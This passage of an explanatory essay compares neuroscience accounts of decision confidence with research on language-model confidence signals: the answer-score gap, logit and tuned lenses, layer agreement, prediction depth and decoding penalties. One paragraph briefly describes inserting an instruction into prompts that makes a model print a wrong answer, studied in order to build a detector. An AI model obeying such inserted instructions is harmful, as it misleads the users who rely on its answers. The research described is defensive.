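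In *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Masset, Ott and colleagues set a higher standard for a signal that supports metacognition. It should come from a statistical computation, predict behaviour that depends on confidence, and be abstract. An abstract signal appears whatever the source of the evidence and guides more than one kind of behaviour. A neuron that signals doubt only about smells, for example, might just be part of how the brain identifies smells. A signal in a language model that worked for trivia questions but not for arithmetic would fail the same standard.

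### Competition between responses and agreement between thoughts

Confidence signals can measure how much support the other possible answers have, not just the strength of evidence for the chosen one. Signals that do this are more similar to the agreement between layers or samples in a language model.

When people press the wrong button in a fast task, electrodes on the scalp pick up a brief negative voltage, called the error-related negativity, within about a tenth of a second. Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen (2004), in *The Neural Basis of Error Detection*, explained it as a sign of conflict between responses. They simulated a task in which people respond to a central letter and try to ignore the letters on either side. Each of the two responses had a unit in a small network. They measured conflict as essentially the product of the two units' activity, which was high only when both were active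 at once.

When the distracting letters trigger the wrong response, the network continues to process the central letter, so the correct response becomes active while the wrong one is still fading. If their activities were 0.5 and 0.6, conflict would be 0.30. After a correct response, further processing supports the same response, and activities of 0.9 and 0.05 would give a conflict of 0.045. The simulated network could therefore detect most of its errors by checking for conflict just after responding, without a separate component that had the right answer.

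On correct trials with distracting letters, conflict occurs mainly before the response, while the network is still resolving the competition. The same amount of conflict can therefore indicate a difficult but correct decision or a mistake, depending on whether it occurs before or after the response. In Fleming and Daw's terms, conflict after the response is a post-decisional signal because it depends on evidence that the choice didn't use.

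Disagreement between a language model's layers resembles the conflict before a response, because all the layers at a given position finish before the program picks a token. But conflict requires two responses to be active together, whereas layers can disagree because one answer replaced another during the calculation. Activity at later tokens that favours a different answer would more closely match the error signal.

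*The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (2012) is about agreement in a more literal sense. Its author, Asher Koriat, proposes that people choosing between two answers bring to mind a small sample of considerations, such as associations, memories and hunches. They choose the answer that most of the sample supports, and their confidence depends on how consistent the sample was. Because people draw on much the same pool of considerations, the sample is also some evidence of what others would answer.

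For example, suppose that 70% of the considerations people might think of favour answer A, and each person samples seven. About 87% of people will find a majority for A and choose it, with an average of 5.2 considerations in its favour. The other 13% will choose B, with an average of only 4.3 in its favour. People who choose the popular answer should therefore be more confident than those who choose the unpopular one, whether or not the popular answer is correct.

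Koriat found in experiments that people were more confident in an answer when most others also chose it, whether or not it was right. On most general-knowledge questions, the popular answer was right, so confidence rose with accuracy. On misleading questions, where most people chose the wrong answer, those who were wrong were more confident than those who were right. When people answered the same question several times, they were also more confident when they gave their usual answer.

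The same reasoning applies to sample agreement in a language model. If a misconception is common in its training text, the model may repeat it in nearly every sample, producing high agreement on a wrong answer. Layer agreement has a further weakness, because each layer of a transformer adds to the running total from earlier layers, whereas Koriat's considerations are at least partly independent. If twenty successive layers favour "Paris", a single early contribution could account for all of them, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than twenty separate votes would be.

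### Four signatures of statistical decision confidence

To decide whether a signal deserves to be called confidence, researchers compare it with what an ideal observer would do. Statistical decision confidence is the probability that a choice is correct given the decision variable behind it. The simplest version is the first-order model with stimuli of varying strength, so the observer's impression is the strength of the stimulus plus random noise. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran and colleagues tested four patterns that follow from this account:

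- **Choice:** the stronger the evidence for an option, the more often the observer should choose it.
- **Signed evidence:** the signal itself should rise steadily as the stimulus moves from strongly favouring one option to strongly favouring the other.
- **Accuracy at fixed difficulty:** among equally difficult trials, those with a larger signal should more often be correct.
- **Folded-X:** as the stimulus gets stronger, confidence should rise on correct trials and fall on errors.

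The choice and signed-evidence patterns show only that the signal follows the stimulus, which a crude score could also do. Accuracy at fixed difficulty is a stricter test, because accuracy varies with the strength of the impression even when the stimulus stays the same. For example, if the stimulus strength is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a choice is right 62% of the time when the impression is 0.25 from zero and 98% of the time when it is 2 from zero.

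The folded-X is the least intuitive, because it seems odd that an observer would be less confident in errors about easy stimuli than in errors about hard ones. The table shows how the pattern arises for an observer with the same noise.

| Stimulus strength | Accuracy | Average distance from zero when right | Average distance from zero when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 1.01 | 0.64 |
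| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

When the stimulus is strong, only a large burst of noise can push the impression to the wrong side of zero, and rarely far past it, so the impressions behind the few remaining errors lie close to zero. The two columns of distances, plotted against stimulus strength, start at the same point and spread apart like an X folded in half. Kepecs and colleagues found this pattern in their rats, and Lak and colleagues found it in their rats' waiting times.

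### Testing the answer-score gap

In a study published in July 2026, Kumaran and colleagues looked for the four patterns in the answer-score gap, the difference between a model's raw scores for two possible answers. They tested four multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Google's Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 12B answered directly, while Google's Gemini Flash 3 wrote out its reasoning first.

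The last two patterns require the signal to vary while the difficulty stays the same, so the researchers replaced neural noise with incidental differences between equally difficult images. In the contrast task, the model had to say which of two patches of visual noise had the higher contrast, and every image had new random noise. In the size task, it had to say which of two circles was larger, and the circles' positions shifted slightly at random. In the shape task, it had to say whether a rounded rectangle was more angular or more round.

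This method has a precedent in the moving-dot experiments, where researchers usually draw a new dot pattern for each trial. But varying the image is not equivalent to neural noise. Kiani and Shadlen's monkeys used their confidence well even when the dots were exactly the same, whereas all the variation in the answer-score gap comes from the image. A larger gap at a fixed contrast difference might mean only that that pair of patches happened to be easier to tell apart. An outside observer with a good enough measure of the image might make the same prediction, so the test can't establish that the model has privileged knowledge of its own reliability.

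Qwen passed all the tests. Its choices followed the stimulus, and the gap changed almost linearly with signed stimulus strength. To test accuracy at fixed difficulty, the researchers sorted 48,000 contrast trials into four bands of stimulus strength and fitted a logistic regression to predict the odds of a correct answer. The coefficient for the magnitude of the gap was 4.12, so each extra unit of gap multiplied those odds by about 62 (e^4.12) among images of similar difficulty. The coefficients for the size and shape trials were smaller but still large, at 1.46 and 1.97.

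Because the four bands are fairly coarse, some of the effect could come from differences in difficulty within each band, but a further analysis makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. On the contrast task, exact stimulus strength alone separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.86, and the gap alone reached 0.91. Together they reached 0.93, so the gap contained information that stimulus strength did not.

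The folded-X pattern was also clear. On the contrast task, the gap rose with stimulus strength on correct trials (slope +8.08) and fell on errors (slope −1.11). The table compares these slopes with some of the study's other results. The units differ between tasks, so the signs matter more than the sizes.

| Model | Task | Slope on correct trials | Slope on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Contrast | +8.08 | −1.11 |
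| Qwen | Size | +7.21 | −3.70 |
| Gemma 3 | Shape | +58.77 | −34.62 |
| Qwen | City populations | +0.30 | −0.15 |
| Gemma 3 | City populations | +0.68 | −0.59 |
| Qwen | Counting in blurred scenes | +0.35 | +0.06 |
| Qwen | Finding an object in blurred scenes | +1.22 | +0.02 |
| Gemini | Counting in blurred scenes | +1.18 | −0.09 |
| Gemini | Finding an object in blurred scenes | +0.62 | +0.14 |

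Excluding the blurred scenes, the folded-X appeared in ten of the eleven combinations of model and task. The exception was Gemma 3 on the contrast task, where the slope on errors was flat. Gemini required a special procedure because a reasoning model's answer is effectively fixed by the time the model writes it, and the scores are then extreme. The researchers cut off Gemini's written reasoning after 90% and asked for an answer. Its accuracy at that point was already about the same as with the full reasoning.

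Biases complicate some of these results. When the two circles were the same size, Qwen would have chosen "below" only about 12.5% of the time. Gemma 4 was so biased on this task that its accuracy was 51%, and the researchers left it out. In the shape task, no objective line separates angular shapes from round ones, so the researchers used the point at which each model was equally likely to give either answer. An "error" was therefore a departure from the model's own usual classification. On this task, the gap predicted something close to Koriat's self-consistency and could not be tested as a predictor of truth.

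### From images to remembered facts

The researchers also asked the models which of two cities had the larger population. The true population ratio served as the stimulus strength, although the models had to rely on what they had learned about each city. Qwen answered only 61.8% of 50,000 comparisons correctly, and the ratio predicted its individual choices poorly. The folded-X pattern still appeared, and larger gaps were associated with higher accuracy among comparisons of similar difficulty.

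This task is the most like the factual questions people ask language models, and on it the gap had an AUROC of just 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing. The signatures describe how a signal behaves on average, so with tens of thousands of trials, a signal can show all of them and still be almost useless for deciding which answers to trust.

### Blurred scenes

The full pattern did not hold on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple objects that vary in shape, colour and material. Qwen and Gemini had to say whether two groups contained the same number of objects, or whether a certain kind of object was present. The researchers blurred the images to make the task harder. Larger gaps were still associated with correct answers, and predicting correctness from both the gap and the amount of blur, rather than from blur alone, raised the AUROC by between 0.03 and 0.07. The gap generally remained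 informative after the researchers accounted for other sources of difficulty, such as crowding and the number of different colours.

On errors, however, the slopes were close to zero or slightly positive, and the folded-X pattern was missing. Kumaran and colleagues describe none of these slopes as negative, although they list −0.09 for Gemini on counting. The gap still rose much faster with image quality when the model was right than when it was wrong.

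Kumaran and colleagues don't regard this as evidence against statistical decision confidence. Blur removes information without favouring either answer, so it is not the kind of stimulus strength the theory describes. They suggest that a model might also use irrelevant information, ignore relevant information, or combine the evidence in a way that isn't Bayesian. As an example of the first, they imagine asking a model which of two items has appeared more often in an experiment. If the model can't separate this from how familiar the items are in general, its confidence could be rational given the evidence it uses and still fail the test.

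This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute. If a folded-X supports the theory, but its absence only shows that the researchers don't know how the model makes the decision, then complex tasks can't provide evidence against the theory. The population ratio in the city comparisons was also an imperfect measure of the model's evidence, yet the folded-X found there counts as support. The safest conclusion is that the answer-score gap behaves like a decision variable in simple two-way choices, and that in complex scenes it is a useful predictor of accuracy, though its nature there is unknown.

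### Is the folded-X necessary or sufficient?

Adler and Ma (2018), in *Limitations of Proposed Signatures of Bayesian Confidence*, showed that an observer can have perfectly Bayesian confidence without showing a folded-X, because the pattern depends on how the experimenter defines the categories. It holds when the two categories don't overlap, as when one patch has the higher contrast. If the same stimulus could belong to either category, it holds only when the observer's noise is high. They concluded that the pattern is neither necessary nor sufficient for Bayesian confidence, and that there may be no substitute for fitting competing models to the data. Kumaran and colleagues accept this limitation and note that the categories in their perceptual tasks don't overlap. But that makes the one exception, Gemma 3's flat slope on the contrast task, harder to dismiss as neutral.

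Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019), in *The Folded X-Pattern Is Not Necessarily a Statistical Signature of Decision Confidence*, identified another hidden assumption, which is that the observer can't tell how difficult each trial is. The observer in the earlier table provides a simple illustration. If this observer also knew the stimulus strength s, an impression at distance m from zero would give a confidence of

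1 / (1 + exp(−2sm))

For an error with the average distance in the table, confidence would be about 65% at a strength of 0.5, 74% at a strength of 1, and 82% at a strength of 2. As strength increases, the impressions behind errors get weaker, but the observer has good reason to trust even a weak impression when the stimulus is clear. Confidence therefore rises on errors as well as on correct trials, even though the observer is still perfectly Bayesian.

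This could help explain the results for the blurred scenes. Blur is visible, and a model that detected it might reasonably favour its answers more strongly when the picture was sharp, even when those answers were wrong. That would flatten or reverse the slope on errors. Experimenters could test this explanation by comparing visible sources of difficulty with ones that can't be seen in the image.

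The opposite inference, from a folded-X to Bayesian confidence, also fails, because confidence in the basic model always increases with the distance of the impression from zero. A signal that tracks the raw distance will therefore rank trials in the same order as one that tracks the true probability, and it will produce the same patterns. Aitchison and colleagues make the more general point that when the evidence is a single number, any quantity that rises with it can account for the same confidence ratings if the person uses suitable cut-offs.

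They got around this by giving people two pieces of evidence, one from each of two displays, so that different rules would rank some trials differently. A rule based only on the difference between the two signals explained people's confidence worst. This doesn't count against the answer-score gap, which is a difference between output scores rather than sensory signals, because those scores could already take the reliability of the evidence into account. Other work supports the view that human confidence takes reliability into account. *Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments* found that people's bets about the location and pitch of sounds closely followed the uncertainty of models built for the same tasks.

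The decisive experiment for language models would vary the reliability of the evidence separately from its strength. An experimenter could degrade some of the contrast images, then compare the model's accuracy on degraded and clear images that produced the same gap. Accuracy should be the same for both if the gap reflects the probability of being right, but lower for the degraded images if it reflects raw evidence. Kumaran and colleagues changed only the strength of the stimulus, so their study can't distinguish between these possibilities.

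The folded-X pattern also doesn't show which of the three models of confidence is correct, because all three produced it in Fleming and Daw's simulations, for different reasons. In the first-order model, observers are less confident in their errors on strong stimuli because those errors come from weak impressions. In the post-decisional and second-order models, observers can also have positive evidence for the other answer. An experimenter who sees only the stimulus and the confidence rating can't tell these explanations apart.

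The models' predictions differ when the experimenter can also measure the internal evidence. In the first-order model, confidence depends only on the strength of the decision variable, so right and wrong answers with equally strong evidence should receive the same confidence. In the other two models, confidence differs between right and wrong answers even when the evidence is equally strong. This is hard to test in an animal because electrodes reach only a small sample of neurons. In a language model, researchers can read the answer-score gap on every trial and compare the stated confidence of right and wrong answers that have the same gap. If right answers receive higher ratings, the ratings must depend on information that the gap doesn't contain.

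## Layer read-outs: does agreement between layers predict correct answers?

Researchers measure the answer-score gap at the end of the model's computation. Layer agreement uses readings from earlier layers, so it could contain information that the final scores have lost. This is hard to test, because a layer may seem to favour a different answer only because it is difficult to read.

### The logit lens

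The model's final scores depend on the vector at layer l plus everything that later layers add to it:

scores = Norm(hₗ + later contributions) · W

Norm is the rescaling step and W is the output matrix. The logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, simply leaves out the later contributions:

LogitLens(hₗ) = Norm(hₗ) · W

On GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the resulting predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final answer. Belrose and colleagues found the method much less reliable on other models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction in more than half of the layers was often just the last token the model had received.

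The logit lens relies on middle layers storing information in the format that the output matrix uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that they may organise it very differently. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) applied the lens to models that label news as real or fake by choosing one of two letters. In the middle layers, the top token was often an ordinary word rather than either letter. Researchers can avoid this by comparing only the scores of the permitted answers, but then one of those answers will come out ahead at every layer, even at layers where the model has not begun to compute the answer.

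The lens is also biased towards some tokens. Suppose the later layers of a model always add 2 points to the score of "the". The logit lens leaves this constant out, so it underrates "the" at every earlier layer. Belrose and colleagues measured the bias by averaging each layer's predictions over a large body of text and comparing the averages with the final layer's. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the difference was 4 to 5 bits, which means the lens underrated the tokens the model usually predicts by a typical factor of 16 to 32. By the same measure, the final predictions of a small model and one about 75 times larger differed by only 0.0068 bits.

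Logit-lens predictions move in predictable directions, which a rational observer's beliefs should not do. Belrose and colleagues therefore concluded that these predictions don't show a model changing its mind in response to evidence.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects each layer's vector before applying the output matrix:

TunedLensₗ(hₗ) = LogitLens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

The vector bₗ approximates what later layers add on average, such as the 2 points for "the". The matrix Aₗ translates between the ways that layer l and the final layer store information. Belrose and colleagues trained both to make the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction. They did not use correct answers as the target, so training didn't reward the lens for learning facts that are absent from the model's own predictions.

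A tuned lens changes what layer agreement means, because it gives the best available prediction, from layer l, of the model's final output. If these predictions match the output from an early layer onward, the answer was predictable early, which is not quite the same as many layers supporting it.

Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the model uses the information that the lens reads. They found the residual stream directions that most influenced the lens and erased them from the model's activations. At the 18th layer of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens had a rank correlation of 0.89 with its influence on the model's output. So the tuned lens mostly reads information that later layers use.

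Even so, read-out methods often differ. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared the logit lens with Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a separate prompt and has the model describe it. At middle layers, the two methods agreed on about 76% of reasoning steps. The logit lens almost never found the correct answer where Patchscopes did not, so it probably misses answers more often than it falsely detects them. Some apparent disagreement between layers may therefore come from the lens missing answers.

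### Counting the layers that agree

Zhihui Xie and colleagues proposed layer agreement as a confidence measure in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency* (2024). They read the prediction ŷₗ at each layer, at the token where the model gives its answer, and count how many match the final prediction ŷ_L:

agreement = (number of layers before L with ŷₗ = ŷ_L) / (L − 1)

If a model has 33 layers and 24 of the first 32 favour its final answer, agreement is 0.75.

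The layers' raw predictions need correcting before they are used to measure agreement. On one set of true-or-false logic puzzles, the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B gave "True" a probability of over 90% whatever the puzzle. Such a layer agrees with the final answer exactly when that answer is "True", so including it would make agreement partly a measure of which answer the model gave.

To remove this bias, Xie and colleagues calculate p(True) / (p(True) + p(False)) at each layer for every question in the dataset, then find each layer's median. They count a layer's prediction for a question as "True" only if the value is at or above that layer's median. If a layer gave six questions values of 0.99, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94, 0.92 and 0.91, the median would be 0.95, so its predictions would be "True" for the first three questions and "False" for the rest, although all six values strongly favour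 "True".

This correction assumes that about half of the statements are true, which Xie and colleagues ensured by balancing their datasets. The correction also needs many questions at once, so a model answering a single question could not calculate the same score. The model could only calculate a similar score if training had given it a fixed correction for each layer.

*Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) describes a measure that needs no such batch. It compares how probable each layer makes the answer with the question present and with it removed:

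Iₗ = Hₗ(answer, without question) − Hₗ(answer, with question)

H is the average of −log p over the answer's tokens. If a layer gives "Paris" a probability of 1% without the question and 20% with it, Iₗ is ln 20, or about 3. If a layer gives "True" a similarly high probability with or without the question, Iₗ is near zero, which cancels much of that bias. The paper combines the values from several layers into a reliability score.

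### A vote weighted by agreement

Xie and colleagues used agreement to improve self-consistency, a common technique in which a program has the model reason through a question many times and takes the most frequent answer. They gave each reasoning path a vote equal to its layer agreement instead of one full vote. Two paths with high agreement can then outvote three with low agreement, as this invented example shows.

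| Path | Answer | Layer agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | 0.52 |
| 2 | True | 0.50 |
| 3 | True | 0.48 |
| 4 | False | 0.85 |
| 5 | False | 0.80 |

"True" wins an ordinary vote by 3 to 2. In the weighted vote, "False" wins by 1.65 to 1.50.

Such reversals require a large difference in agreement, because two paths beat three only if their average agreement is more than 1.5 times as high. Agreement is rarely very low, since after balancing, even a layer whose prediction is unrelated to the final answer will match it about half the time.

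One of the paper's examples has a smaller difference. Mistral-7B was given a list of invented facts and asked whether Polly, a "jompus", was amenable. The path with the highest agreement, 0.875, followed the facts to the correct answer. The path with the lowest, 0.656, included the made-up step "Jompuses are impuses" and reached the wrong answer. If votes were weighted by agreement, two paths at the higher value would total 1.75 and lose to three at the lower value, which would total 1.97. Among 40 paths with these two values, the correct answer would need at least 18 paths to win, so weighting by agreement mostly affects close votes.

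### Comparison with the output margin

The final layer already provides a lot of information about confidence, so a useful confidence signal should improve on it. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) reports that, on 12,032 difficult multiple-choice questions, DeepSeek-v3.2 gave its chosen answer an average probability of 0.554 when it was right and 0.249 when it was wrong.

Xie and colleagues therefore included the output margin as a baseline, which is the probability of the top answer token minus that of the runner-up. When only two answers are plausible, the margin depends entirely on the answer-score gap. The gap of 3 in the earlier Paris and Lyon example gives a margin of about 0.90.

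The experiments used Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral-7B, and the larger Mixtral 8×7B. The four tasks were yes-or-no questions about a passage, tracking whether a coin was still heads up after several people each flipped it or left it alone, and two kinds of logic puzzle. Every answer was "True" or "False". The models either reasoned step by step or broke the question into simpler ones (least-to-most prompting). The table shows accuracy averaged over the four tasks, with 40 reasoning paths per question.

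| Model | Prompting | Ordinary vote | Weighted by output margin | Weighted by agreement | Agreement with learned layer weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Step by step | 61.8% | 62.2% | 62.4% | 63.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | Least-to-most | 69.8% | 70.3% | 71.0% | 73.4% |
| Llama-2-13B | Step by step | 68.9% | 69.9% | 70.6% | 71.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | Least-to-most | 79.1% | 79.6% | 79.4% | 80.8% |
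| Mistral-7B | Step by step | 74.6% | 74.9% | 76.1% | 76.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Least-to-most | 78.4% | 79.2% | 79.1% | 81.2% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | Step by step | 79.6% | 80.1% | 80.6% | 81.1% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | Least-to-most | 83.1% | 83.6% | 83.2% | 84.4% |

The paper highlights improvements of 1.8 to 4.9 percentage points, which match the gain of the agreement-weighted vote over a single answer with step-by-step reasoning. An ordinary vote already provides 1.0 to 3.4 points of that gain. The accuracy of simple agreement ranged from 0.4 points below to 1.2 points above that of the output margin, and averaged 0.3 points above. Simple agreement was better for all four models with step-by-step reasoning but worse for three of the four with least-to-most prompting.

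The gains over the output margin are larger in the last column, at 0.8 to 3.1 points. For this version, Xie and colleagues used 500 separate questions from each dataset to learn how much weight to give each layer, which makes it closer to a trained probe than to a count of agreeing layers. The output margin received no comparable training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the intermediate layers from that of the extra data. But weights learned on one kind of logic puzzle worked almost as well on the other tasks, which suggests that the same layers tend to be informative across tasks.

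### Why reasoning lowers agreement

Xie and colleagues found that written reasoning made models more accurate but reduced the agreement between their layers. Among answers reached by reasoning, wrong ones still had lower agreement than right ones. Agreement can therefore help rank answers produced the same way, but a cut-off chosen for direct answers would be misleading for reasoned ones.

Xie and colleagues trained probes to tell true from false statements at every layer of Llama-2-7B and after every reasoning step. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning progressed, but in the last two steps, probes on middle layers did better than probes on later ones. They suggest that middle layers gather the information needed for the answer and later layers don't fully use it. As evidence, they found that attention in the middle layers focused on the question and the reasoning, while the components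 that most strongly promoted the final answer were concentrated in later layers.

This evidence is correlational and has another possible explanation. Without written reasoning, the layers may agree because they all rely on the same superficial cue. If so, the drop in agreement with reasoning would be an improvement, because the reasoning adds information that overrides the cue partway through the calculation.

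Predictions read from intermediate layers are clearly more accurate than the final layer's in some cases where the prompt is misleading. Belrose and colleagues gave models worked examples with wrong answers before asking a similar question. In three small models, accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last one. They also inserted an instruction to print a particular wrong answer into multiple-choice prompts for Pythia 12B. A detector trained only on the layer-by-layer predictions for normal prompts identified the altered ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on five of nine tasks. It performed much worse on some others, and a detector that used raw activations from one middle layer was at least as good on most tasks.

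### When a model settles on its answer

Another way to summarise the layers is to find the point after which the top prediction no longer changes, which researchers call the prediction depth. It can rank answers differently from agreement. Here are two invented sequences of predictions from an eight-layer model that ends up choosing A:

| Layers 1 to 8 | Layer agreement | Prediction depth |
|---|---|---|
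| A A A A A B A A | 6/7 = 0.86 | 7 |
| B B B A A A A A | 4/7 = 0.57 | 4 |

The model in the top row has more agreement but settles later, because of one brief change near the end.

Belrose and colleagues tested whether prediction depth reflects difficulty. Using 143 versions of Pythia 12B saved during training, they found when the model's answer to each question became stable. Questions that took longer to learn tended to have greater prediction depth, with rank correlations between 0.16 and 0.66 across the 11 tasks they list when measured with the tuned lens. The correlation depended heavily on the choice of lens. On a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, it was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens.

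If late settling mainly indicates a hard question, it should also predict errors. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) tested this in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, using the tuned lens on five models and 11 multiple-choice datasets. They averaged the probability of the chosen answer at each layer, separately for right and wrong answers. The two curves had nearly the same shape and rose sharply at the same layers. After the rise, the probability was consistently lower for wrong answers, but this difference can be seen in the final probability without looking at earlier layers.

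Averages can hide differences between individual questions, so Kim and colleagues also correlated prediction depth with whether each answer was wrong. They state that 97% of the correlations were positive and 80% were below 0.3. But of the 85 correlations in their table, which includes several versions of some datasets, 81 (95%) are positive and 58 (68%) are below 0.3. By either count, wrong answers tend to settle later, but the relationship is usually weak. The highest correlation, 0.48, accounts for less than a quarter of the variation.

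Kim and colleagues suggest that the relationship may strengthen as models become more competent, because the difference in depth between right and wrong answers was larger on datasets where a model did well. This trend was statistically significant in only two of the five models, and not in the two largest.

These results are compatible with those of Xie and colleagues. A weak signal can separate right from wrong answers on average, and slightly improve a vote among 40 paths, but be a poor predictor of whether any single answer is correct.

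### Late changes that accompany better answers

In models that write long chains of reasoning, late changes can be a good sign. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, compare the whole distribution of predictions at each layer, p, with the final one, q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

H is entropy. Measured in bits, the divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. A token counts as a "deep-thinking token" if its divergence first drops to 0.5 or less in roughly the last 15% of the layers. In a 36-layer model, that means layer 31 or later. Chen and colleagues then calculate what share of the model's output tokens are deep-thinking tokens.

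The researchers tested eight versions of reasoning models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS, on three sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions. A higher share of deep-thinking tokens was associated with higher accuracy in 30 of the 32 combinations of model version and question set. The average correlation with accuracy was 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the best measure based on final-layer confidence and −0.59 for text length.

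These correlations look much stronger than those of Kim and colleagues partly because Chen and colleagues sorted the responses into five groups and correlated the group averages, which removes most of the variation between individual responses. With only five points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant on its own. The consistency across combinations is better evidence than the size of any one correlation.

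Chen and colleagues measured every token of the reasoning, not just the answer, so their result is compatible with the idea that disagreement between layers about an answer is a bad sign. They observed that words such as "and" and "is" often settle early, while the results of calculations settle late. A response with a high share of late-settling tokens may simply contain more calculation and less filler. They also found that as a model repeated the answer "13", the answer gradually settled in earlier layers. A reading taken where the model restates its conclusion could therefore show high agreement even if the conclusion was hard to reach.

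### Penalising disagreement between middle layers

Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026), in *Listen to the Layers*, use disagreement to choose what the model writes. They don't turn the layers' vectors into predictions. Instead, they average the vectors over a short span of text, giving Hⱼ for layer j, and measure how much the direction of this average changes across the middle third of the model. They have two versions of the score:

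D₁ = (1/N) Σ [1 − cos(Hⱼ, Hⱼ₊₁)]

D₂ = (1/N) Σ [1 − cos(Hⱼ, H_L)]

N is the number of middle layers, and cos is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. D₁ compares each middle layer with the next layer, and D₂ compares each middle layer with the final one. Vectors can change direction without changing the predicted answer, so these scores are only loosely related to layer agreement.

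At points where several continuations are plausible, the program generates a few candidate spans and picks the one with the highest value of

log p · (1 + αD)

where p is the span's probability and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one span has a log-probability of −2.0 and a disagreement score of 0.3, and another has −2.2 and 0.1. With α at 1, their values are −2.60 and −2.42, so the program picks the less probable but more stable span.

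Subbalakshmi and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The middle row is a control in which α is 0, so the program still chooses among spans but ignores disagreement.

| Method | Truthful | Informative | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
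| Ordinary greedy decoding | 66.0% | 57.3% | 37.8% |
| Choosing among spans, no penalty | 76.3% | 55.4% | 42.2% |
| Choosing among spans, with penalty (D₁, α = 1) | 80.0% | 62.8% | 50.2% |

Choosing among spans accounts for about 10 of the 14 points gained in truthfulness. The penalty adds the other 4 or so and makes the answers more informative. On the combined score, however, greedy decoding was 2 to 3 points better for Qwen-2.5-14B and slightly better for Qwen-2.5-32B.

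The choice of layers also mattered. In a test with the Llama model, using all layers instead of the middle third reduced the combined score from 48.1% to 42.8%, about the same as with no penalty. This fits the view that disagreement in early and late layers often reflects normal processing rather than doubt.

### Confidence readings before the final layer

Researchers can also read confidence from a single intermediate layer, without checking whether layers agree. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) score how closely a layer's vector points towards the output weights of the token that layer ranks highest. They compared the last three layers of three models on four reasoning datasets. Scores from layers before the final one often predicted correct answers, but the final layer had the highest AUROC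 in 9 of the 12 model-dataset pairs.

They then nudged the activations in the direction that increased the score. For the two smaller models, this raised accuracy on all four datasets, by 0.4 to 4.8 percentage points. The confidence intervals were wide, at about ±6 points on the two smallest datasets. The gains were largest among the least confident answers, and Liu and colleagues warn that the method can reinforce errors made with high confidence. The experiment shows that the directions behind the score affect the answer, but not that the model itself uses such a score, because the researchers' program calculated the score and applied the nudge.

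In *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief*, Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025) applied layer read-outs to stated confidence. They asked models to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 9, then averaged each digit's score across the last several layers. They converted these averages into probabilities and calculated the expected rating instead of taking the most likely digit.

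For Llama 3 8B on trivia questions, the calibration error was 0.28 with the most likely digit from the final layer, 0.19 with the expected rating from that layer, and 0.02 with the expected rating after averaging over layers. The last method's AUROC was only 0.62, compared with 0.61 for the best alternative, so like signal B in the first section, it was well calibrated but discriminated poorly. Averaging may have helped mainly by making extreme ratings more moderate, which would correct overconfidence without adding information about individual answers. Across the four models, the method's average AUROC was 1 to 7 points above that of the best alternative. Xiao and colleagues found that using only the last few layers gave nearly the best results.

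Trained probes sometimes do better at earlier layers. In *SpanUQ* (2026), for example, they were most accurate just past the middle of the model. But a probe can learn any pattern that predicts errors, whereas a lens shows only support for particular tokens.

### What agreement adds to the final probability

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) tested whether a model's last hidden vector contains information about errors that is missing from its output scores. The researchers divided the vector into a part that strongly affects the scores and a part that barely affects them. The second part predicted correctness well on its own, but adding it to the first improved the prediction very little, so the first part already contained most of its information. Because the test covered only the last hidden vector, a middle layer could still hold information about errors that later layers erase,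 as happened with the misleading examples.

None of the comparisons above holds the answer-score gap fixed while agreement varies. The closest comparison is the vote by Xie and colleagues, where replacing the output margin with simple agreement improved accuracy by about a third of a percentage point on average. So on ordinary questions, agreement appears to be mostly another measure of first-order confidence. It probably adds more when something in the prompt makes later layers override a correct answer.

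These studies also don't show that models detect agreement between their own layers. The erasure test by Belrose and colleagues shows that later layers use the information behind an intermediate prediction, but not that they check whether that prediction matches the final one. In the voting and decoding methods, a separate program compares the predictions and acts on the result.

A model could in principle make the comparison itself, because later tokens can read the answer token's vector at each depth. At those tokens, a middle layer could read the earlier prediction and a later layer could read the final one, and the model could lower its stated confidence if they differ. To test this, an experimenter could shift the answer token's middle-layer vector towards a different answer, then cancel the shift a few layers later so that the answer and its score gap stay the same. If the model uses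 layer agreement, its stated confidence should fall more than after an equally large shift in a random direction.

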